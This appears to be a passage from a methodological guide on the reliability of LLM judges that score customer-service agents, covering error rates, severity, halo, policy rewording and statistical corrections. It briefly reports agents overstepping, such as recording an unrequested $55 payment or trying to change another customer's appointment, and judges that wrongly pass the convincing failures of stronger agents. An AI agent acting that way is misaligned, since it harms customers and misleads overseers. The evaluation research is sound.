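The two judges caught almost the same share of violations, but three-quarters of the judge's flags in *PROBE* were wrong. That judge matched the graders 40% of the time, while always answering "no violation" would have matched them 80% of the time. Repeated calls to the judge agreed more than 90% of the time, so its errors were consistent. If it scored the shop's 100 refunds with the same error rates, giving a 1 for every flag and a 5 for everything else, it would report an average of about 2.0 instead of 4.6.

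The *CXBench* judge was more reliable when it flagged a case than when it passed one. The expert upheld 83 of its 87 flags, but 10 of the 33 cases it passed were failures. A company that reviews only flagged cases will find its judge's false alarms but none of its misses. The *CXBench* figures may also overstate the judge's accuracy, because the researchers used the expert's labels on these same 120 transcripts to refine the judge.

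### Why the errors point in different directions

#### How common violations are

The share of flags that are right depends on how common violations are. Suppose a company uses a judge with the error rates from *CXBench* on 1,000 cases, of which only 50 contain violations. The judge would catch about 45 of the 50, but it would also flag about 141 of the 950 compliant cases. Only 24% of its flags would be right, the same as in *PROBE*. About 5 of the 814 cases it passed would contain violations, a much lower share than in *CXBench*. Misses this rare are hard to find, since a reviewer who read 100 passed cases at random would see no violations about half the time.

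The mix of cases explains only part of the gap between the two studies. If 20% of cases contained violations, as in *PROBE*, about 60% of the *CXBench* judge's flags would still be correct. The rest comes from how often each judge flagged compliant cases.

#### How the researchers chose the cases

Yang and colleagues selected for misses by keeping violations that a model had failed to notice. *PROBE* probably selected for false alarms, because most of the models it tested were trained with rewards that depended partly on the judge and favoured conversations the judge would flag. Neither study's error rates would necessarily hold for a random sample of a company's conversations.

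A sample of customers' complaints would also contain few of the breaches that cost the shop money, because customers complain when an agent wrongly refuses a refund but rarely when it pays them too much.

#### What the prompt asks for

The prompt in *PROBE* told the judge that it was "auditing" the assistant, gave it one rule and part of a conversation, and required a label of violation or no violation. This may have encouraged the judge to look for faults, and it couldn't answer that a rule didn't apply. The graders upheld none of the judge's flags for the rule about confirmation. Over 90% of the agent's tool calls were searches, so the agent rarely made a change that needed confirmation, and the judge may have been flagging turns with nothing to confirm. The shop's "not applicable" option for required checks might prevent some false alarms of this kind.

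Rules that require the agent to mention something carry a similar risk. An agent can mention a premium option once and then discuss luggage for three turns. A judge that sees only the later turns may conclude that the agent never mentioned the premium option.

The effect of a false alarm also depends on how the prompt combines its findings. In *CXBench*, one failed requirement, however minor, fails the whole case. A judge using a five-point rubric could give the same case a 4, which would reduce the effect of a false alarm about a minor requirement, but only if the anchors separate minor breaches from serious ones.

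These explanations are partly guesswork, because *PROBE* and *CXBench* didn't change one part of the prompt at a time. The τ²-bench study changed only whether the prompt included the policy. Adding it hardly changed the verdicts of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol far stricter.

#### Which standard the graders used

Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent false alarms on τ²-bench may have been correct. The graders had agreed to judge compliance by how each case ended, but the policy also contains rules about procedure, so a judge that correctly applies those rules will seem too strict to them. For example, the graders would probably have passed the retail agent that GPT-6 Sol, a later model, failed for sending a message and a tool call in the same turn.

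In *CXBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol flagged only 4 of 27 compliant cases. It was given a checklist written for each task instead of the whole policy, and the expert, like the model, judged the process. The low number of false alarms makes it unlikely that the model is inherently too strict. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show how much the checklist, the shared standard, and refining the judge on the same transcripts each contributed to the improvement.

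The shop can avoid this confusion by giving its graders and its judge the same written rule on corrected mistakes. If the judge usually cites clauses that the graders had agreed to ignore when it gives low scores in disputed cases, the judge and the graders are applying different standards, and a more capable judge won't help.

#### What the judge can see

A judge can answer the question it is given correctly and still miss a violation in material it doesn't see. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested agents on 555 customer-management tasks at the software company Salesforce. The judge, GPT-5 mini, read the customer's instructions and the agent's replies, but not the tool calls, and decided whether the agent had communicated what it should. Code checked the agent's actions separately.

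Three people rated 108 of the judge's decisions, with two of them rating each decision. In the 96 decisions on which both raters agreed, the judge missed no failures and raised four false alarms. The sample deliberately included extra failures, so these counts aren't an estimate of the judge's accuracy on all tasks.

In a separate set of runs, however, the judge accepted the agent's replies in 2,195 cases, and 252 of these (11.5%) failed the checks on what the agent had done. In most of these failures, the agent had left out a required tool call or hadn't made it often enough. In one case, the agent tried twice to unschedule another customer's appointment. The software blocked both attempts, the agent then refused politely, and the judge accepted the refusal. The raters could not have caught such an error because they saw only what the judge saw, so high agreement between a judge and its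 raters can hide errors that both miss.

Missing evidence can also cause false alarms. Some agents in the τ²-bench study needed approval from a second model before they could change the database. That model received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail case, the status showing that an order could still be changed came at character 950. The model rejected a legitimate change five times, and the software ended the case without making it. The judge then passed the case despite the missing change.

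Code checks also miss violations. Banerjee and colleagues deliberately chose 16 executions to test their checks and had a person audit them. The code had accepted two of the eight executions that the auditor rejected. In one of those two, the customer asked only for a receipt, but the agent recorded another $55 payment. The task's checks did not limit the number of payments.

#### Which model does the judging

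Models given the same conversations and guidelines can err in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues also tested reward models, which developers train to predict which answers people will prefer. One, based on Llama 3.1, judged 95% to 97% of compliant turns correctly but caught only 35% to 47% of violations. Another, a small InternLM2 model, caught about 90% to 96% of violations but judged only 14% to 25% of compliant turns correctly.

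A stronger model seems to help when a weaker one misses obvious breaches. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 34 of the 53 wrong decisions on τ²-bench, compared with 6 for GPT-4.1 mini. But it also failed 10 more of the fully correct cases than the weaker model did. A company that upgrades its judge may therefore see its agent's scores fall even though the agent hasn't changed.

There is less evidence about GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than GPT-5.6 Sol. *CXBench* used both models to judge the same 720 transcripts, and the final process verdicts agreed in 92% of cases. Some of that agreement was automatic, because each verdict also depended on fixed rules in code, which failed some cases whatever the judge decided. The overall share of cases that passed on both outcome and process barely changed, from 13.9% to 14.7%, but for one agent, GLM-5.1, it rose from 21.7% to 28.3%. The comparison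 shows that GPT-6 Astra would give similar results overall, but it doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra's verdicts are more accurate.

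## Lenient judges, halo effects and sensitivity to wording

### Severity and leniency

A severe judge, one that consistently scores too low, can rank a shop's agents correctly and still fail many cases that deserve to pass. The scores alone can't show that the judge is severe, because careless agents also get low averages.

Laskar and colleagues had five judges score the 17 agents in Dialpad's test. The best agent, GPT-5.4, passed 33.8% of its 500 cases under one judge and 58.6% under another. The averages below cover those 17 agents and an 18th that the team tested separately.

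| Judge | Workflow adherence (average) | Guardrail compliance (average) | Cases GPT-5.4 passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.35 | 3.71 | 33.8% |
| GPT-5 | 2.42 | 4.03 | 36.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 4.37 | 45.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.72 | 4.11 | 50.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.03 | 4.58 | 58.6% |

The agents' ranking was much more stable than their pass rates. All five judges put the same three agents first, second and third. GPT-5, which was also one of the agents, ranked from fifth to seventh.

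Pairs of judges gave the same pass/fail verdict on 84.2% of individual conversations on average. But most conversations failed, which makes agreement by chance more likely, and the mean kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.524. Kappa ranged from 0.412 for GPT-5 and Qwen to 0.647 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A judge's severity also depends on the dimension. Gemini gave the lowest average for workflow adherence and the second highest for guardrail compliance, so adding a fixed amount to all its scores would correct one dimension and distort the other. A judge's average also doesn't determine how many cases it passes. Gemini and GPT-5.5 had almost the same average for workflow adherence, but Gemini passed more cases for each of the 17 agents. Its workflow scores were more spread out (a standard deviation of 1.44, compared with 1.09), so more of them probably reached the pass mark of 4, and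 its higher guardrail scores would also have increased the number of passes.

No human graders scored these conversations, so Gemma is lenient only compared with the other judges, and its scores might be the closest to those people would give. Some of the disagreement is random, because each judge scored each conversation only once, and some may come from the rubric's unanchored levels.

#### Similar order, different scores

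The gap was wider in DRIP-R, where Borkakoty and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Medium 3.5 score the same 320 conversations with the same rubric. Mistral's average for policy adherence was 4.63, while the other two averaged about 2.6. Mistral's ranking of the conversations was broadly similar to the other judges' (rank correlation of 0.51 with each), but its weighted kappa with GPT-5.4 was only 0.08.

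A difference in severity can lower kappa this much because quadratic weighted kappa depends on the gap between the two averages. If r is the correlation between two judges' scores, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and b is the gap between their averages, then

κ = 2 r s₁ s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + b²)

If r is 0.51 and both standard deviations are 1, kappa is also 0.51 when the averages are equal. It falls to 1.02/6, or 0.17, when the averages are two points apart. Mistral's kappa was lower still, perhaps because its scores bunched near 5, which would make its standard deviation smaller.

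GPT-5.4 and Claude agreed more closely on policy adherence, with a rank correlation of 0.65 and a kappa of 0.54. But on how well the result served the customer and the company, Mistral agreed with Claude more closely (a kappa of 0.63) than GPT-5.4 did (0.39). So a judge can be far too lenient on one dimension and still agree with other judges on another.

#### Twelve judges on essays

Neither experiment compares these gaps with normal differences between human raters. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) does so using student essays, with the hypotheses and main analyses fixed before the data were collected. Twelve LLM judges from four developers scored 977 Portuguese essays three times each on the five dimensions used in Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each dimension has six levels, from 0 to 200 points, for a maximum total of 1,000. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English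 essays, each already scored by two trained people.

On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge (Llama 3.3 70B) averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe (Claude Sonnet 4.6) averaged 189 below. The 219-point gap is equivalent to more than one full level on every dimension. Choosing a judge by its correlation with human scores would not have revealed this gap, since all 12 correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56. On the English essays, the most lenient and most severe judges differed by 15% to 33% of the score range, while the two trained people differed by about 1%.

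The spread at Dialpad was similar, at 18% of the range for workflow adherence and 22% for guardrail compliance, so judges also differ greatly in severity when scoring policy use. But a particular judge's severity on essays doesn't carry over to policy scoring. It changed substantially between the two sets of essays, and also changed when the judges gave the same Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five. The essay judges gave only numbers, without reasoning first, and their rubrics described general writing quality. Anchors that depend on logged events might leave judges less room to be harsh or lenient, but the audit didn't test any.

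#### Correcting severity

The simplest correction is to have people score a sample, measure the judge's average error and subtract it. In tests on other essays from the Portuguese set, this reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 167 with 10 human-scored essays and to 160 with 100. Adjusting the spread of the scores as well as their average reduced the error to 154. Most of the error remained because the judges also disagreed with people about which essays were better.

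The effect on pass/fail decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed with one severe judge, Amazon's Nova Lite. After correction with 100 essays, wrongful fails dropped to 10% but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so the judge was still wrong on about a quarter of the essays.

A single correction also assumes that a judge is equally severe with good and bad work. On two of the four English essay sets, judges were harsher on the better essays, and on a third they were harsher on the weaker ones.

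Adding a constant to the judge's scores could make some of the shop's correct scores wrong. If the judge correctly gives required checks a 5 but gives late checks a 2 instead of a 3, and half the cases are late checks, its average will be half a point too low. Adding half a point to every score would turn the correct 5s into 5.5s. The shop would do better to compare the judge's scores with its graders' scores at each level and rewrite the anchor that the judge misapplies.

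### Halo

A judge may also show a halo effect, letting one good impression raise unrelated scores. Suppose an agent refunds the correct $170 and explains the fee clearly, but never calls the identity tool. Under the shop's rubric, it should get a 5 for its decision, a 1 for required checks and a 5 for its statements, and the low score for checks caps the case at 2. If the clear explanation leads the judge to give required checks a 3, the cap no longer applies and the case scores 4.3.

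Good agents are often good at several things, and one mistake can break two rules, so scores can rise and fall together without a halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's overall quality, the difficulty of the dimension and the judge's severity. If the differences between actual and predicted scores are correlated across dimensions, one impression may be influencing several of the judge's scores.

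On the Portuguese essays, these correlations averaged 0.26 across the 12 judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The planned comparison suggested that judges showed more halo than trained people, whose average was about 0.15, but the people had scored English essays on other dimensions. When the judges scored two sets of the same English essays on the same dimensions as the people, the result reversed:

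| English essays | Judges (median) | Two trained people |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli added this second comparison after seeing the first result and considers the question unresolved. The measure is sensitive to whether the model includes the judges. Without them, the same people's values had been between 0.00 and 0.26.

There is clearer evidence that scoring each dimension in a separate call reduces the halo effect. When six of the cheaper judges scored this way, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. Dialpad's prompt also includes an instruction against halo, which costs less than separate calls, but its experiment didn't test whether the instruction works as well.

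The essay results probably apply best to qualities that a judge has to assess as a whole, such as the clarity of an explanation. The halo effect should be weaker when the anchor depends on whether the identity tool returned "verified" before the refund, since the judge can look that up.

### Rewording the policy

If a company rewrites its policy to make it easier to read without changing any rule, an agent's scores for the same conduct shouldn't change. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* with judges that read records of agents at work and labelled the agents' conduct safe or unsafe under a written policy, rather than scoring it on a five-point scale.

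The team rewrote the policy in three ways: changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, and moving exceptions from the middle of the text to a section at the front. In the shop's policy, the last change would put "a supervisor may grant an exception" before the rules on returns and fees. Three people had to agree that each rewrite kept the policy's meaning, including its exceptions and how much risk it allowed.

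To allow for random variation, the researchers also reran each original prompt three times and subtracted the changes that occurred even when the prompt stayed the same. The last three columns show the remaining changes in percentage points.

| Judge | Verdicts changed on identical reruns | New sentence structure | Synonyms | Moved exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 |
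| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 |

Three of the four smaller judges were most sensitive to moving the exceptions, while the fourth, Gemini 3 Flash, was most sensitive to sentence structure. All four changed some verdicts even on cases that human annotators considered clear.

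A changed verdict can be better than the original. In one of the paper's examples, an agent correctly refused an illegal request, but the judge repeatedly called its conduct unsafe. When the exceptions were moved to the front, the judge called the conduct safe.

The judges did respond to the policy's meaning. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. But adding irrelevant version numbers and notes from a review committee also changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly towards unsafe. The judge with the highest figure, GPT-5.4 mini, also changed 6.8% of its verdicts when rerun with nothing changed.

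#### Is a stronger judge the answer?

Weng and colleagues classify GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable judge in the test, as fragile, which seems too harsh. It changed its verdict no more often after a rewrite than on an identical rerun. The classification rests partly on the finding that 31% of its changed verdicts involved a clear case and a rewrite that kept the meaning. But about 30% would fall into this group if the changes were purely random, because the study sampled equal numbers of clear and ambiguous cases for this analysis and three of its five kinds of rewrite kept the meaning (the other two slightly changed the policy's emphasis). The 31% therefore looks like ordinary randomness, which the shop could reduce with repeated calls.

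A stronger judge is a reasonable choice, but the shop would still have to test it on its own policy. GPT-5.4 mini was the least sensitive of the four smaller judges under one policy and the most sensitive under another.

More detailed instructions can also help. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tested small edits to the judge's prompt, such as typos, line breaks and synonyms. It measured inconsistency on an index where 0 is perfect and up to 0.1 is acceptable. When GPT-4o rated how natural chat replies sounded on a three-point scale, detailed instructions lowered the index from 0.28 to 0.10, and asking for reasoning as well lowered it to 0.01. But for GPT-4o mini, asking for reasoning as well raised it from 0.21 to 0.47.

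Even the labels of the score levels can affect a judge's accuracy. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), replacing ordinary numbers with Roman numerals usually brought GPT-4o's scores closer to the reference scores, but generally made DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models less accurate.

None of these results shows how far rewording a policy would move a score on the shop's rubric. A change from safe to unsafe could correspond to a fall from 4 to 3 or from 5 to 1. The shop can measure the effect by having the judge score the same transcripts under the old and new wording. It can also rerun the old wording to see how much scores vary by chance.

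### When the judge changes

The essay audit also compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the Portuguese essays.

| Older and newer judge | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, but they varied in direction, and the two Claude Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions. A shift of 133 points is 13% of the range, or about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. A shop whose agent fell from 4.2 to 3.7 after such an update might waste weeks looking for a fault in the agent.

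To detect such shifts, the shop can have both versions of the judge score a fixed set of transcripts. Sunkavalli estimates that 20 essays would reveal any of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, while the smallest would need about 100. The shop might need more or fewer transcripts, depending on how much the two versions differ from case to case.

Companies can't always keep an old judge to avoid an update. During the audit, Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable before it could score the English essays. A company that has to switch can correct each version's scores separately against human scores. In a simulation with 100 human-scored essays per version, this removed the false 133-point drop on average and usually left an error of less than 13 points.

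### When the agent changes

A fixed set of old transcripts can't show whether the judge makes different mistakes on a new agent. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* studied this with pass/fail verdicts. In one part of the study, four judges assessed 1,240 conversations from τ-bench, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each attempted 155 airline and retail tasks four times.

GPT-4o succeeded 9 percentage points less often than Claude on the retail tasks when scored by the final state of the database, but 17.8 points more often when judged by GPT-6 Sol. The main reason for the reversal seems to be the rule against sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, an average of 7.4 times in each successful retail case, while GPT-4o averaged 0.5.

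GPT-6 Sol failed 350 of Claude's roughly 391 successful conversations across both domains and cited this rule in about 111 of those failures. It also failed 236 of GPT-4o's roughly 348 successes, but never for this reason. If the 111 conversations had passed, GPT-6 Sol would have failed about 61% of Claude's successes and 68% of GPT-4o's. The rule could account for all of Claude's disadvantage, but many of the other rejections remain unexplained.

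These rejections are errors only when judged against the database, since the policy does contain the rule. On a five-level rubric, this breach could score a 4, which would record Claude's habit without treating it as seriously as an unauthorised refund.

The other three judges had the opposite problem. They accepted Claude's failed conversations 17 to 23 points more often than GPT-4o's failures on the same tasks. With only two agents, it's unclear whether this was because Claude was more capable. In a larger test with 35 coding agents, judges also accepted failed work more often when the agent was more capable. After allowing for which tasks the agents failed, the gap between the stronger and weaker halves of the agents was 21 to 26 points. Those judges saw only the problem and the proposed code, so the gap may be a different size for refunds, but a stronger customer-service agent might also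 make its mistakes look more convincing.

A judge's graded scores can be close to a human's on average but differ more for a particular agent. In *PsychAgent* (2026), a study of AI counsellors, a judge's average differed from one human rater's by 0.02 points overall, but the judge scored one of the agents 0.17 points lower than the human did.

#### Corrections that go out of date

A company might measure the judge's error rates on the old agent and use them to correct the new agent's pass rate. If q is the share of cases that the judge passes, f is the share of bad cases that it wrongly passes, and t is the share of good cases that it rightly passes, then

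estimated success rate = (q − f) / (t − f)

Suppose the judge passed 90% of the old agent's good cases and 60% of its bad ones. Both the old and new agents succeed half the time, but the new agent's failures are more convincing, and the judge passes 70% of them. The judged success rate rises from 75% to 80%, a false gain of 5 points. Correcting the new score with the old agent's pass rates gives (0.80 − 0.60)/(0.90 − 0.60), or 67%, which enlarges the false gain to 17 points.

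When *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* compared older and newer coding agents, the correction raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of 60 comparisons worse. The paper recommends checking a sample of cases from both versions on the same tasks.

Combining judges from different developers helps if their errors are in opposite directions. On τ-bench, requiring three of the four judges to pass a conversation reduced the error in the comparison between Claude and GPT-4o to 2.7 points for airline tasks and 0.5 for retail. On the coding tasks, where all the judges favoured stronger agents, a majority vote of three gave an average error of 4.3 points, slightly worse than a single judge's.

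### Length and model family

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which scored how well agents handled customer complaints, found no sign that its judge rewarded long answers. After accounting for the agent and the type of complaint, longer responses did not score higher overall, and they tended to score lower on how the agent treated the customer. A preference for length could still be hidden in these results, because difficult conversations often run longer and also go worse. A firmer test would add harmless sentences to a transcript and score it again.

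Judges might also favour agents from their own developer. Borkakoty and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.4 gave OpenAI's agents a larger advantage than the other judges did. They found no sign of this in the pooled results, but only one of their four agents came from a developer other than OpenAI.

At Dialpad, GPT-5 was the only one of five judges to rank GPT-5 above Qwen3.5-27B, the agent the team tested separately. The difference was 13 of 500 conversations, and GPT-5.5, also from OpenAI, ranked the Qwen agent higher.

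The pass/fail evidence is mixed too. On τ-bench, GPT-6 Sol favoured GPT-4o, but GPT-5 mini, another OpenAI model, favoured Claude. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* also examined 14 cases in which judges assessed web agents from their own model family. A Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, and a Qwen judge accepted Qwen's successes 10.8 points more often. But a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often, and judges from other developers also accepted them less often. Some judges may favour their own family, but these studies give much stronger evidence that judges differ in severity.

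## From scores to a verdict on an agent

Even with a perfect judge, a company has to turn hundreds of scores into one claim, such as "this agent applies our refund policy correctly". The way it combines the scores can change the verdict.

### Four ways to combine the same scores

Suppose two agents each make 100 refunds, and the judge correctly scores both on required checks. Agent A gets 95 fives and 5 ones, and agent B gets 80 fives and 20 fours. Under the shop's anchors, A's ones mean that it paid five people it had never verified. B's fours mean that it called the refund tool too early 20 times, but the software blocked every call.

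| Summary | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Share scoring 4 or more | 95% | 100% |
| Share scoring 5 | 95% | 80% |
| Refunds scoring 1 | 5 | 0 |

The agents look equally good by average score. B does better with a cut-off of 4, but A does better with a cut-off of 5, although A's mistakes are far worse. Only the number of 1s shows directly that A paid unverified people.

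The shop could also report each agent's lowest dimension. If A scores 5 for its decisions and statements, its average over all three dimensions is 4.93, and its lowest dimension is only slightly lower, at 4.8. Taking the lowest score within each case works better because it keeps A's five cases at 1 visible. However, random errors by the judge will lower this minimum, and the effect grows with the number of dimensions in the rubric.

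Counting serious breaches requires a rubric or judge that separates them from minor ones. The judge in *CXBench* labels each finding critical, major or minor, although the benchmark's pass rate doesn't use these labels. A company could use the labels to count critical failures separately.

An agent that commits no serious breach in 100 randomly chosen cases could still have a true breach rate as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% interval). Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 clean cases. Both figures assume that the judge catches every breach. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimated that a judge monitoring live transaction agents caught only about 20% of failure patterns. If a judge caught 20% of breaches, the true rate could be nearly 15% even with no flags in 100 cases.

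### A one-point shift at the cut-off

At Dialpad, Laskar and colleagues pass an agent only if it scores at least 4 on both workflow adherence and guardrail compliance. The agent must also have resolved the request, transferred it appropriately or correctly declared it out of scope. It must not have claimed an action it never took, and it must have passed the rule-based checks. A program combines these conditions, so the judge never gives an overall verdict. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* uses a similar rule but sets no minimum for guardrail compliance, so pass rates from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

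To see how severity affects such a rule, suppose 100 conversations meet every condition except possibly the one on workflow adherence. The middle column gives their correct workflow scores, and the other two give the scores from a judge that is one point too severe or too lenient, within the limits of the scale.

| Workflow score | Severe judge | Correct | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 50 |
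| 4 | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| 2 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| 1 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 20% | 50% | 75% |

The pass rate varies this much because 55 of the 100 conversations deserve a 3 or a 4, the scores next to the cut-off. If half deserved a 5 and half a 1, the pass rate would be 50% under all three judges. At Dialpad, the judge that passed GPT-5.4 least often gave it an average workflow score of 3.25, and the judge that passed it most often gave it 4.03. A company that publishes a pass rate should also publish the share of cases at each score.

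### Correcting a pass rate with graders' labels

If graders have labelled some of the cases, the shop can estimate the judge's error rates and correct its pass rate with the same formula that failed when the old agent's error rates were applied to a new one. Suppose the judge passes 95% of compliant cases and 40% of non-compliant ones, and reports a pass rate of 73%. If 600 of 1,000 cases comply, the judge passes 570 of them, plus 160 of the other 400, which makes 730. Working backwards from 73% gives

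estimated true rate = (0.73 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.33 / 0.55 = 60%

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The correction can raise a pass rate as well as lower it. With these error rates, the judge overstates the compliance rate of any agent that complies in less than 89% of cases and understates it for better agents. The judge also shrinks the differences between agents, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 5.5.

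The correction rests on four assumptions:

- The graders' labels are right.
- The judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled cases as on the cases it scores alone.
- The labelled compliant cases are typical of compliant cases, and the labelled non-compliant cases are typical of non-compliant ones.
- The judge passes compliant cases more often than non-compliant ones. If the two rates are close, the formula divides by a number near zero and the estimate becomes unstable.

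#### The cost of a small labelled sample

Suppose graders label 100 of the 1,000 cases at random and find that 60 comply. The judge passed 57 of those 60 and 16 of the other 40, which gives the error rates above. Forty cases are too few for a precise estimate of the 40% rate at which the judge passes non-compliant cases, and dividing by 0.55 nearly doubles any error. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the agent's true rate.

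| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 73% | 70% to 76% |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 60% | 46% to 74% |
| The graders' 100 labels alone | 60% | 50% to 70% |
| Labels and judge combined | 60% | 52% to 68% |

The raw rate has the narrowest interval, but that interval misses the true value. The correction fixes the bias but is less precise than using the graders' labels alone. More judged cases wouldn't change that, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled sample. Lee and colleagues also found that none of seven judges of general chat answers was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. On an easier chat benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

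The last row uses a family of methods called prediction-powered inference. It starts with the graders' result and uses the judge to adjust for luck in the choice of sample:

estimate = graders' rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other cases − judge's rate on the sample)

If the judge passes a smaller share of the other cases than of the sample, the sample was probably a little too easy, so the estimate falls. The weight λ depends on how well the judge predicts the graders' labels. It is about 0.6 in this example and would be near 0 for a useless judge. Here, 100 labels combined with the judge's scores are about as informative as 150 labels alone.

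Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, even the plain version (λ fixed at 1) is more precise than Rogan and Gladen's correction unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on people's choices between pairs of chat answers, with 10% of the data labelled. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with a tuned λ and 76 to 96 with the older correction. The judges were poor at this task, which hurts the older correction most.

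The combined method also works for averaging scores on the 1 to 5 scale. The shop first replaces each judge score with the average score graders gave to the cases the judge scored that way. For example, a 4 from the judge might become 3.4. The shop then adjusts for any error that remains in the labelled sample. Extending Rogan and Gladen's correction to five levels is harder, because it requires estimating how often the judge gives each score to cases that deserve each level. Lee and colleagues suggest merging levels that have too few examples.

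#### High agreement doesn't remove the need for correction

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against skipping these corrections even when the judge agrees closely with the graders. For many agreement measures, raw judge scores in its simulations were most likely to show a false difference when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random error.

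Arawjo's software gives no results with fewer than 15 human labels. He considers a judge worth using if its squared correlation with graders is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in the shop's example has a squared correlation of 0.37, which is consistent with its modest benefit.

### When error rates differ between agents

Correcting one agent's score with the judge's error rates on another can also reverse their ranking. Suppose agent C complies in 50% of cases, and the judge passes 60% of C's mistakes, compared with 40% of agent A's. The judge's pass rate for C is 77.5%, and correcting it with the error rates measured on A gives 68%. C then appears 8 points better than A, although it is 10 points worse.

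A judge can have different error rates for different agents, even without knowing which agent it is scoring, if it finds some transcripts harder than others. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of transcripts but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length may not have caused the drop, but the judges' error rates would still be different for an agent that produces longer transcripts.

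Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents whose transcripts differed in this way. Even when the correction used the judge's exact average error rates, its estimates were off by up to 24.5 points, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. When people instead checked a random sample of each agent's cases, the average error for every agent was below 0.3 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal with real models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. With separate labels for each model, the combined method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap. The judge could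 barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, which no correction can fully fix.

Separate labels can go out of date too. Suppose agent A's compliance rises from 60% to 80% the next month while the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge now passes 84% of cases. Subtracting last month's 13-point gap between judge and graders gives 71%, while Rogan and Gladen's older correction gives the right answer, 80%. Their correction suits situations where the mix of cases changes but the judge's error rates don't. The combined method suits a fresh random sample from each agent, which is safer because it doesn't depend on stable error rates.

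### Why a reliability coefficient can't replace labels

Some statistics seem to measure a judge's reliability without human labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* examines one of them, KR-20, which psychologists have long used for tests whose items are marked right or wrong. KR-20 is high when responses that pass one item tend to pass the others.

In the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked answers to science questions against ten-item checklists. The researcher had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable output, KR-20 was almost the same for the judge's verdicts (0.522) as for the correct ones (0.523), even though the judge had made errors on 4.7% of the items.

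KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, widening the range of quality raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. If the shop's agent handled nearly all its cases equally well, even a perfect judge would get a low coefficient. Errors can also raise KR-20 when the judge makes several on the same answer, because they make that answer look consistently good or bad.

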